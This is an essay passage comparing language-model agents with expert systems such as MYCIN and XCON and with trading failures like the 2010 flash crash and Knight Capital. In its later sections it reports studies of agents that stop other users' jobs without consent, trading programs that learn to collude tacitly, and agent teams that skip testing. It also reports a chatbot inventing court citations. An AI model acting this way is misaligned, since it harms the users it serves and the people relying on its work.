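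With 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The first rule falls 0.3 short of certainty, and the second closes 40 per cent of that gap. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

MYCIN's builders describe the weaknesses of this arithmetic in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of their book. The total approaches 1 quickly. Ten rules at only 0.2 each give 0.89, even if they all rest on much the same evidence. An early version also subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine favourable rules might add up to 0.999, but a single unfavourable rule at 0.8 would reduce that to 0.199, just below MYCIN's 0.2 threshold for considering a conclusion. The team changed the formula in about 1977.

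The numbers were also hard to interpret, even in rules written in plain English, because the experts had mixed likelihood with danger. They gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* bacteria in burned patients, partly because those infections are often fatal. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicted the formulas for combining them. The program worked anyway, probably because it only had to identify a group of likely causes of an infection. When the team made small changes to the certainty factors, the program's advice hardly changed.

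### As good as the specialists, but never on the wards

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to choose drugs for it before the laboratory has identified the cause. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists from Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside experts then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

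| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
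| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are very few. The safe conclusion is that it prescribed about as well as the specialists did, which was remarkable enough. (In a hospital, somebody would still have had to suspect meningitis and order the tests before MYCIN could do anything.)

The team had intended to try MYCIN on the wards but never did, and they retired the program's infection rules in 1978. The last chapter of the book, *Major Lessons from This Work*, gives several reasons. Few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions when they knew some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. They also couldn't enter an important fact until MYCIN prompted them for it. The computers that could run it were expensive, and it covered too few diseases to justify the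 cost. Doctors at a teaching hospital either didn't need help with antibiotics or didn't want it. The team had assumed that people would use a program that met a real need and performed well, but they came to think this was naive.

None of these reasons has much to do with where the knowledge came from. A learned system with the same keyboard and the same 50 questions probably wouldn't have reached patients either, so MYCIN's failure to reach them is weak evidence against written rules.

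### XCON and the price of keeping rules up to date

DEC's factories began using XCON, originally called R1, regularly in January 1980. A typical order for one of DEC's VAX computers involved about 90 components, and customers often left out a part or chose parts that didn't fit together. As McDermott (1981) describes in *R1*, the program added or replaced parts as necessary, then drew diagrams of how the parts should be arranged and connected. DEC had previously tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job.

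XCON used forward chaining, the reverse of MYCIN's method. It started with the facts in the order and applied any rule whose conditions they met. For example, a rule might add a cable if the order included a disk drive but no cable for it. The new cable became another fact, which might trigger further rules, and the program continued until the configuration was complete. Forward chaining suits a task in which all the data are available at the start and the answer has to be built piece by piece, while MYCIN's method suits one in which somebody has to spend time supplying each fact.

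Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95 to 98 per cent accurate and saved DEC about $25 million a year. Thomas Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* says that DEC itself boasted of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system together. Both dollar figures are rough, but the program was clearly worth having.

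Maintaining XCON also took a great deal of work. It began with 480 rules. As Soloway et al. (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, it had 6,200 after seven years, and about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. The program still performed well enough, but engineers found it increasingly hard to change, so DEC designed a new rule language and started to rewrite the program. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

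An expert system is much harder to correct when it has thousands of rules. XCON had 6,200, and an engineer who changed one had to work out what it would do in combination with the others. This weakens a common contrast with language models, that anyone can correct an expert system by editing a rule.

### Brittleness, the bottleneck and the bust

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once tried to fool MYCIN by telling it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this. MYCIN had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, but evidently nobody had written one that connected pregnancy with amniotic fluid. Its builders admitted that they had no protection against malicious or ignorant users.

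They could write another rule for that case, but there is no end to such cases. The most ambitious attempt to cover them all was Cyc, a project Doug Lenat started in the 1980s to write down general everyday knowledge. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to some 30 million rules but has not fulfilled that hope, partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent.

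Getting knowledge out of experts was slow even in a narrow field. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules behind it and went back to the specialist. MYCIN's builders called this process the critical bottleneck. They tried to let doctors enter rules without an engineer and largely failed. They considered having a program read medical journals, but simplifying the articles enough for it would have been as much work as writing the rules. When their experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reaching agreement, and its best solution was to appoint a "czar" to keep the rules consistent.

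Companies wanted expert systems because human experts were scarce and expensive, but those that bought the software had to hire other scarce and expensive people to maintain it. Few could afford a maintenance staff close to DEC's 59 people, and the market collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON) had described nearly this outcome in 1984, as a worst case that some people were calling the "AI Winter". Senator's *Implications for AI Research* draws lessons from the collapse for the language-model boom, and notes that such busts damage research funding as well as commercial investment.

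According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, companies continued to automate complicated processes with encoded rules in the 1990s but called it "business logic". So the technique lasted where an organisation could state its own rules, while the expert systems industry failed mostly in trying to capture experts' judgement.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Researchers found a way around the bottleneck long before AI agents. The word "flies" is a verb in "time flies like an arrow" but part of a noun in "fruit flies like a banana". To tell the difference, it helps to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Most AI researchers of the 1970s concluded that a program would need an enormous store of such facts before it could handle language.

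A speech recognition group at IBM instead had a computer estimate how likely each word was to follow another, using text that included 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case against the company. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced handwritten rules in most research on language processing.

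If a break means learning from data what people used to write down, it came well before AI agents. Language models extended the approach from choosing words to answering questions, and agents extended it to choosing actions. From the beginning, these statistical models have had the drawback that the numbers inside them don't correspond to particular pieces of knowledge, so nobody can find a mistaken piece and correct it.

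### Telling a system something

Bădică and colleagues describe this drawback using two operations from the older field. "Tell" permanently adds a fact or a rule to the knowledge base, and "Ask" queries it. A language model answers questions but has no proper "Tell", because a fact in the prompt lasts only for that session.

Developers can make up for this in several ways. They can write standing instructions, which the scaffold places in the model's input on every run. They can give the agent a memory, such as a file of notes from earlier jobs. They can also use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the input. All three partly restore the knowledge base of an expert system, because they keep knowledge outside the weights, as text that a person can read, date and correct.

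They don't bring back the inference engine. Suppose the warehouse manager adds a line to the agent's instructions: "Supplier A is insolvent. Never order from it." Deleting Supplier A from the expert system's list makes another order to it impossible, but the added line only makes one unlikely. The model might overlook the line among hundreds of other instructions, or fail to recognise Supplier A under a different trading name. If the fact is in a document instead, a search for "pump seals" might not find it.

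The manager can get the old guarantee back by having a programmer make the purchase form reject Supplier A's account number. This works for any rule that somebody can state exactly, which is also where expert systems did best. It doesn't work for an instruction like "keep us supplied cheaply". A company that adds another instruction after every mistake may also eventually run into XCON's maintenance problem, and it gets no error message when two instructions contradict each other.

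### Asking for reasons

MYCIN's builders surveyed doctors and concluded that they wouldn't accept advice from a program that couldn't explain itself. Language models seem to be very good at explaining themselves. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites as a key strength the models' ability to explain a diagnosis in ordinary language, which may help a physician check it.

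But a language model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text. If the manager asks why the agent chose Supplier B, the model generates a plausible answer from its input, and nothing ensures that the answer matches the calculation that led to B. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that a model's output can be convincing even when its reasoning is incomplete or rests on accidental associations between words. Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because it becomes part of the input for the next step, but the choice may still depend on something the written reasoning leaves out.

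The record of an agent's actions is more dependable. Ordinary code runs the tools, so it can log that the agent opened the insolvency notice at 10.02 and wrote to Supplier B at 10.03. The manager can therefore find out what the agent read and did, but cannot be certain why it preferred B.

MYCIN's explanations had a different fault. They were accurate but incomplete. When the team tried to teach medical students with the same rules, it found that the rules left out too much of the medicine. A rule might link a symptom directly to a disease and skip the two or three causes in between. The strategy for making a diagnosis was only implicit in the order of the conditions. The builders declined to publish the rules for doctors to read because they thought the rules made little sense apart from the program.

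### An expert system against language models

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) directly compared DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, with ChatGPT (using GPT-4) and Gemini 1.5. DXplain has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and links them to some 6,100 findings. It ranks diseases by a rough kind of probability instead of chaining if-then rules as MYCIN did, but people built its knowledge base by hand, as they did MYCIN's.

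The researchers used 36 difficult cases from real patients. They had found no sign that anyone had published them, so the language models had probably not seen them in training. Each system had to list 25 possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the right one:

| | Without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 56% | 72% |
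| ChatGPT | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini | 39% | 58% |

DXplain did best, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the study came from the laboratory that develops DXplain. It also needed far more human help. Three physicians read each case and marked the findings, and two members of the research team translated these into the program's fixed vocabulary. The language models used the cases as written. In a sample of the cases, all three physicians agreed on only about 20 per cent of the findings that at least one of them considered relevant, which gives some idea of the difficulty knowledge engineers faced in the 1980s.

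The systems tended to miss different cases. DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 7 of the 12 cases that ChatGPT missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed, while at least one of the language models listed it in 6 of the 9 that DXplain missed. Together the three listed the right diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases, but a doctor who consulted them all would have up to 75 suggestions to read for each patient. Feldman and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of system, and early work indicates that a language model can do the tedious translation into DXplain's vocabulary.

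The language models dated from March 2024, so their scores are out of date. A newer study tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, all of them named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they were consistently poor at the earlier step of listing the possibilities, which is all that DXplain does. The study compared language models only with one another, and Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the tests ran from January to December 2025, before the current generation of models. The study therefore does not show whether the best models of late 2026 would beat DXplain, though they might well.

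### Silence and guessing

A common view is that expert systems gave no answer when a question went beyond their knowledge, whereas language models make one up. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a lawyer who submitted a brief citing court decisions that an early version of ChatGPT had invented. When the other side challenged the citations, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too. In 2025 Feldman and colleagues still listed such fabrication among the main weaknesses of language models.

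How often a model guesses is separate from how much it knows. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. One knows 90 of the answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, so it makes five errors. The other knows 40 and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest, so it makes six.

An expert system reaches no conclusion when none of its rules apply, so its builders did not have to teach it to decline. A language model can always produce a next word, so its developers have to train it to decline. How often it guesses therefore depends partly on that training, as well as on the fact that it learned from data.

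Expert systems were also less likely to stop when their knowledge failed than their reputation suggests. MYCIN accepted the man with amniotic fluid without flagging an error. DXplain left a torn aorta off its list of 25 diseases because its profile of that condition counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against it, and it ranked the other diseases as usual. A program with written rules stops when no rule fits, but when a wrong rule fits, it states its answer as confidently as a language model does.

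### What people can still check

Feldman and colleagues could explain most of DXplain's failures. In one case, the profile of a disease lacked a particular blood protein, and in another, the weight for long-lasting pain was wrong. Several patients had rare diseases with vague symptoms, and the program favours common diseases. Someone can fix the first two faults in an afternoon and test the result. The researchers don't offer similar explanations for ChatGPT's and Gemini's failures, and probably couldn't have, since neither model has disease entries that a person could open.

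They could also confirm that DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 of the correct diagnoses. A hospital could likewise have printed MYCIN's list of 120 organisms and known, before the first patient arrived, which organisms the program would never identify. Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, so its users discover the limits of its knowledge through use.

Reading an expert system's rules was never enough to show that it was reliable. MYCIN's builders found that logical checks could reveal gaps and conflicts, but that the best test of a set of rules was to run it on cases. They didn't think anyone could prove the system's conclusions correct. So a buyer who has to rely on trials to judge an AI agent is in a more familiar position than it may seem.

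The trials have to be larger, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. One run per case was enough for MYCIN, but an agent that fails on a certain case one time in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of passing it thirty times in a row. The cases are also harder to choose. The ten patients were a small sample, but they all had the same disease, and it is much less clear what would be a fair sample of everything the warehouse manager might ask an agent to do.

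A language model is a break with the expert system by Arthur's test of a new working principle, and Haigh's contrast between explicit code and knowledge spread across weights is sound. The change has affected inspection more clearly than accuracy. In the one direct comparison, a hand-built system and two early language models were too close in accuracy to rank, but only the hand-built system's owners could see what it covered and why it had failed. Where mistakes would be serious, that is a good reason to keep rules in ordinary code if people can state them exactly, and to leave the rest to the model.

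## Algorithmic trading: whether fast automated systems fail in the same way

A program can help cause a disaster even if it is simple enough for anyone to check. On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The selling program at the centre of the crash correctly followed one short rule. The harm came from how other traders and their programs responded, so AI agents might be vulnerable to the same kind of failure even though nobody wrote their rules.

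### Selling by volume

An investor who tries to sell $4 billion of an asset all at once will get a bad price. Large investors therefore use execution algorithms, which split one big order into many small ones placed over time. The investor has already decided what to sell, so the algorithm sets only the timing and size of the small orders. It can base these on the time, the price or how much others are trading.

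The idea behind selling by volume is that a busy market can absorb more. If the investor sets the share at 9 per cent, the algorithm counts the contracts traded in the last minute and sells 9 per cent of that number in the next. It sells 900 contracts when volume is 10,000 a minute, and 2,700 when volume rises to 30,000.

But volume counts trades, not buyers. If a contract changes hands five times before it reaches somebody who wants to keep it, volume goes up by five. The algorithm's own sales can therefore make it sell faster. Suppose other people's business comes to 9,100 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within the minute. Volume in minute t is then

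Vₜ = 9,100 + k × 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁.

If every contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, k is 1 and volume settles at 10,000. If k is 8, volume climbs towards 32,500 and the algorithm ends up selling 2,925 contracts a minute, although no new buyer has arrived to keep them. The price has to fall until one does. If k is 12, volume never settles, and the algorithm sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell. (The numbers are invented, and k would not stay constant in a real market.)

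### The crash of 6 May 2010

The order behind the crash was for E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each was worth about $50,000, and all traded on one electronic exchange, run by the CME in Chicago. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated together and released their findings that September. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the executive summary.

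Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The main events followed within minutes:

- **2:32.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owns. The algorithm aims for 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume and ignores price and time.
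- **2:41.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. They seldom hold more than that, so over the next few minutes they sell about 2,000. The price falls by about 3 per cent in four minutes. Volume rises, and the algorithm speeds up.
- **2:45:13.** With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders buy from and sell to one another. In 14 seconds they trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7 per cent.
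- **2:45:28.** The exchange's software halts trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to recover.

The halt was automatic. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the software stops trading when waiting orders would move the E-Mini more than six index points at once. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Trading then resumed with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day.

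How much the selling program was to blame is disputed. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation did not convince everyone in the business. The whole order was 1.3 per cent of the E-Minis traded that day. The regulators' figures also show that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, so it sold faster while prices were recovering than while they were falling. Fast selling alone therefore can't have caused the crash, and the shortage of buyers must have mattered at least as much. The same company had earlier made a similar sale by entering some orders by hand and using algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

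### When every firm pauses

A second crisis began in individual shares at about the time the first one ended. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could work out what was happening. The systems stopped as designed, and staff then had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

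Trading went on without them. Many market-makers had a duty to quote a price at all times, which they met by posting "stub quotes" at prices they never expected anyone to accept. These were sometimes the only quotes left, so ordinary investors' orders to sell at whatever price was available went through at a penny a share, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices were at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

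The exchange ended one crisis by halting all trading in the E-Mini, which gave buyers time to come back. Firms helped cause the other by halting their own systems one by one, which made each firm safer but left fewer buyers in the market. Stopping when something strange happens is a good design for a single machine, but it can be a bad one when many machines do it.

Even if AI agents had better judgement than the 2010 algorithm, that wouldn't prevent a failure that consists of everyone sensibly leaving the market at once. A language model told to sell $4 billion of contracts "without causing trouble" might well notice a 5 per cent fall in a few minutes and stop, which the 2010 algorithm couldn't do. But the people at the trading firms also noticed the fall, and many of them stopped trading.

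### Sixteen accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including the account on each side. From over 15,000 accounts, they picked out the middlemen, which bought and sold all day but held little at any time. They called the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They classified the accounts using the three earlier days, so an account that behaved unusually in the crash stayed in its group.

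The 16 accounts handled 34 per cent of trading on the earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash. Their combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' combined holding never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the halt, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The middlemen traded so much that they seemed able to buy this excess, but they were never going to keep more than a fraction of it.

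Second by second, the fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, both before and during the crash. The slower Market Makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders hadn't triggered the crash, but that their response to it had made prices more volatile.

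If that is right, testing each of the fast programs on 5 May would have found nothing wrong. The study covers only one contract and can't show orders that never led to a trade, so it doesn't rule out odd behaviour elsewhere. But it is good evidence that a market can fail while its busiest programs trade as usual.

### Knight Capital's old code

The trading firm Knight Capital had a much more ordinary failure on 1 August 2012, described in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). For each large "parent" order, Knight's order router sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent order was filled. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether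 Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The flag that switched on this code had once switched on Power Peg. A technician mistakenly left the new code off one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When flagged orders reached that server, it ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

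Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and the company lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. While the faulty trading continued, engineers guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started running Power Peg as well.

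Unlike the flash crash, Knight's failure came from a fault in one firm's software, and a second technician with a checklist could have prevented it. Almost the same fault could occur in an AI agent, because the scaffold around a language model is ordinary code that people install on servers. The warehouse's purchase form could place the same order a thousand times for the same reason, however good the model's judgement was.

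### Controls and their assumptions

Regulators and exchanges had some protections in place before these events and added others afterwards. Each protection depends on an assumption about the system it controls.

| Control | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | A broker's software rejects orders that are too big, oddly priced or repeated, or that would take a firm past its capital limit | Someone can describe a bad order in numbers, and every order goes through the check |
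| Price bands | Exchanges refuse trades outside a range around the recent price | The recent price is a fair guide to the right one |
| Trading pauses | An exchange stops all trading in a product for a short time | Buyers will come back if they have time to think |
| Kill switches | A firm or an exchange disconnects a program | Someone can tell that the program is faulty, and stopping it is safer than letting it run |
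| Testing duties | A firm tests code and checks its installation before using it | The program will behave in the market as it did in the test |

The SEC adopted its rule on pre-trade limits, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, and it didn't appear on the screen staff used to watch the positions. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It later agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first under the rule.

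Price bands restrict trading less than a pause does. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* described a proposal that regulators were still considering. After a sharp move, trades could continue within the band, and the market would return to normal when new orders arrived at acceptable prices. American stock exchanges have since introduced a version of this.

The controls in the first and last rows of the table would have helped Knight a great deal, but they would have done little for the E-Mini market, because each of the selling program's small orders was legitimate and the program worked as intended. A kill switch would also have been of little use there, since there was no faulty program to switch off, and switching off the fast traders would have removed buyers. Only the pauses and bands, which apply to the market as a whole, address a failure that comes from interaction.

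The testing row is the least certain for AI agents. A firm can retest an old trading program after every change, which Knight failed to do. With a language model, one test run is weak evidence of how it will behave, and the model's maker may replace it with a new version whose differences nobody can list line by line.

### Three generations of financial automation

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) divides the history of automation in finance into three generations. In algorithmic finance, programs carry out narrow rules, as the 2010 selling program did. In machine-learning finance, models learn to make predictions from data. In what Gong calls agentic finance, AI systems read news and market data, interpret them, propose a strategy and sometimes place the trades.

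Gong sees this as more than an improvement in the models, because machines now do more of the work. This is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. In 2010 a person chose to hedge, picked the contract, set the 9 per cent and told the algorithm to ignore the price. An agent told to reduce the fund's risk might make all of those choices itself. By that standard, the newest generation breaks with earlier systems in how work is divided between people and machines.

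Gong's account of what could go wrong in a market with AI agents largely continues the older account of algorithmic trading. The risk depends on how varied the agents are, how directly their decisions lead to trades, how many of them rely on the same providers, how much freedom they have and how well regulators can see them. The first two factors apply to the flash crash as much as to any future crash. Gong puts these factors into a mathematical model of a market, but the accompanying data study is exploratory and doesn't test the whole model.

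Agents seem to do little actual trading so far. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents serving as supervised assistants and as tools for limited tasks. A news report on Euronext's website cites a Cambridge survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms said they already used agentic AI, but the report adds that trading firms mostly limit it to lower-risk operational work. So nobody has yet seen how a market full of language-model agents behaves under stress, and the evidence has to come from older crashes, simulations and warnings.

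### What central bankers worry about

The Bank of England has given several of those warnings. In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep*, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, described two ways in which trading models that learn for themselves could threaten financial stability. They could make markets brittle by all behaving alike, or they could learn to pursue profit in ways that harm the public, for example by making a shock worse. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though he named herding as a possible one.

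By April 2026 the Bank of England was using simulations to study herding, in which many traders buy or sell together, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden gave a speech on how agents could affect cyber risk, markets and payments. In *Agents of change* (2026), she warned that central banks had to adapt fast. The possibility of a market meltdown drew the most attention. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) sums this up as a fear that agents would act identically rather than irrationally.

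Breeden also doubted that a person could check everything an agent does, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. In case faulty models cause a collapse, the Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. These measures would extend the 2010 controls rather than replace them.

Trading firms were already using the same software before AI agents. The mutual fund company's algorithm came from Barclays Capital, and many other firms used it too, each with its own settings. But each firm still decided for itself what to sell. With AI agents, the similarity could extend to that decision, because agents that run on the same language model might read the same news and decide to sell for the same reasons.

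### Alike without an agreement

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the harm that comes from agents responding alike. Nine agents in a group each chose where to send a request, and the group could complete eight jobs only if at least six requests went to option A and at least two to option B. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was the same for all nine members of a group in one condition and different for each member in the other. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently.

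A model called Sol also made nearly the same overall choices in both conditions, sending 160 of 216 requests to A when groups shared a number and 158 when they didn't. But with a shared number, 17 of the 24 groups sent all nine requests to A, and no group completed all eight jobs. Nine groups completed all eight with mixed numbers. The average decision was equally good in both conditions, so an examiner who looked at agents one at a time would have missed the problem. It is also mildly encouraging that agents with the same underlying model behaved differently once they had different information.

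The same thing could happen with rubber seals. Suppose a hundred warehouses like the one that uses 40 a week have agents built on one model, and all the agents read a report that Supplier B may close. If each orders an extra 180 seals to be safe, Supplier B receives orders for 18,000 in one morning, which is four and a half weeks of their usual demand. Its price goes up and its stock runs out. Agents that check again in the afternoon take both as signs that the report was true, and order more. Like the selling program, they treat the effects of their own actions as new information about the market.

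Automated traders can also profit by acting alike. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs, acting as speculators, learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively, and all of them made higher profits than they would have under competition.

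The researchers found two routes to this result. When prices were fairly easy to read, an unusual price meant that somebody had probably traded too aggressively. A program responded by trading aggressively for a while itself, which made cheating unprofitable. When prices were noisy, the programs learned badly. One would try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck and never try it again. Because they all made this mistake, they all traded cautiously and profited as a result.

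Those programs were much simpler than language models, and a simulated market leaves out most of what real traders do. The work shows that learned trading programs can end up coordinating without an agreement, which is a problem for competition law because cases usually depend on finding one. It also shows that this risk applies to learning programs in general, so machine-learning finance, the middle generation in Gong's history, would be enough to create it.

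### Teams with one goal

Agents that work together can fail in a less dramatic way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

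Nobody could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was about 35 points lower with two other models and at most 5 points lower with the two least capable. In a second job, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. People can't safely predict how a model will behave in a team from how it behaves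 alone, or even from how it behaves in another kind of team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who leave it to others to help. Each coder looked after its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, and team agents that noticed missed patients were less likely to try to fix the problem. Single agents were 24 points ahead of teams on average across the models, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. In the recommender job, the same behaviour explained the gap consistently for only one model.

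The labels in this analysis came from another language model, which was given the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but it may still have applied the neglect label more readily to runs that went badly. The two targets also conflicted, so a team that missed more patients was saving more money. The gap therefore shows that teams made a different choice from the single agents, and it isn't evidence that they were less able.

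Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Both measures would be familiar in a hospital or a construction firm. In further tests with consulting proposals, a similar arrangement worked well for the model with the clearest gap.

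### Teams with many masters

A market is different because its members work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served one user and all the agents drew on a shared resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result in three of the settings when team members could message one another.

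| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants put together a shared food order or booked a trip. One user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

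The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI and Qwen models had the opposite problem, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. In the clinic, agents often had the facts they needed about an urgent patient and still didn't book the appointment. Being able to send messages didn't fix this, since teams that couldn't send them often did as well or better by relying on shared patient notes.

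The personal assistants' failures most closely resemble the flash crash. In at least 94 per cent of the team runs that reached a final order, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request, but the request reached its working text in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of them. When it did not, the agent acted on outdated information about what others wanted, much as the selling program acted on the last minute's volume. One effective fix was a software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, which, like the five-second halt, gave information time to catch up. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs, 73 per cent succeeded with the rule, against 46 per cent without it.

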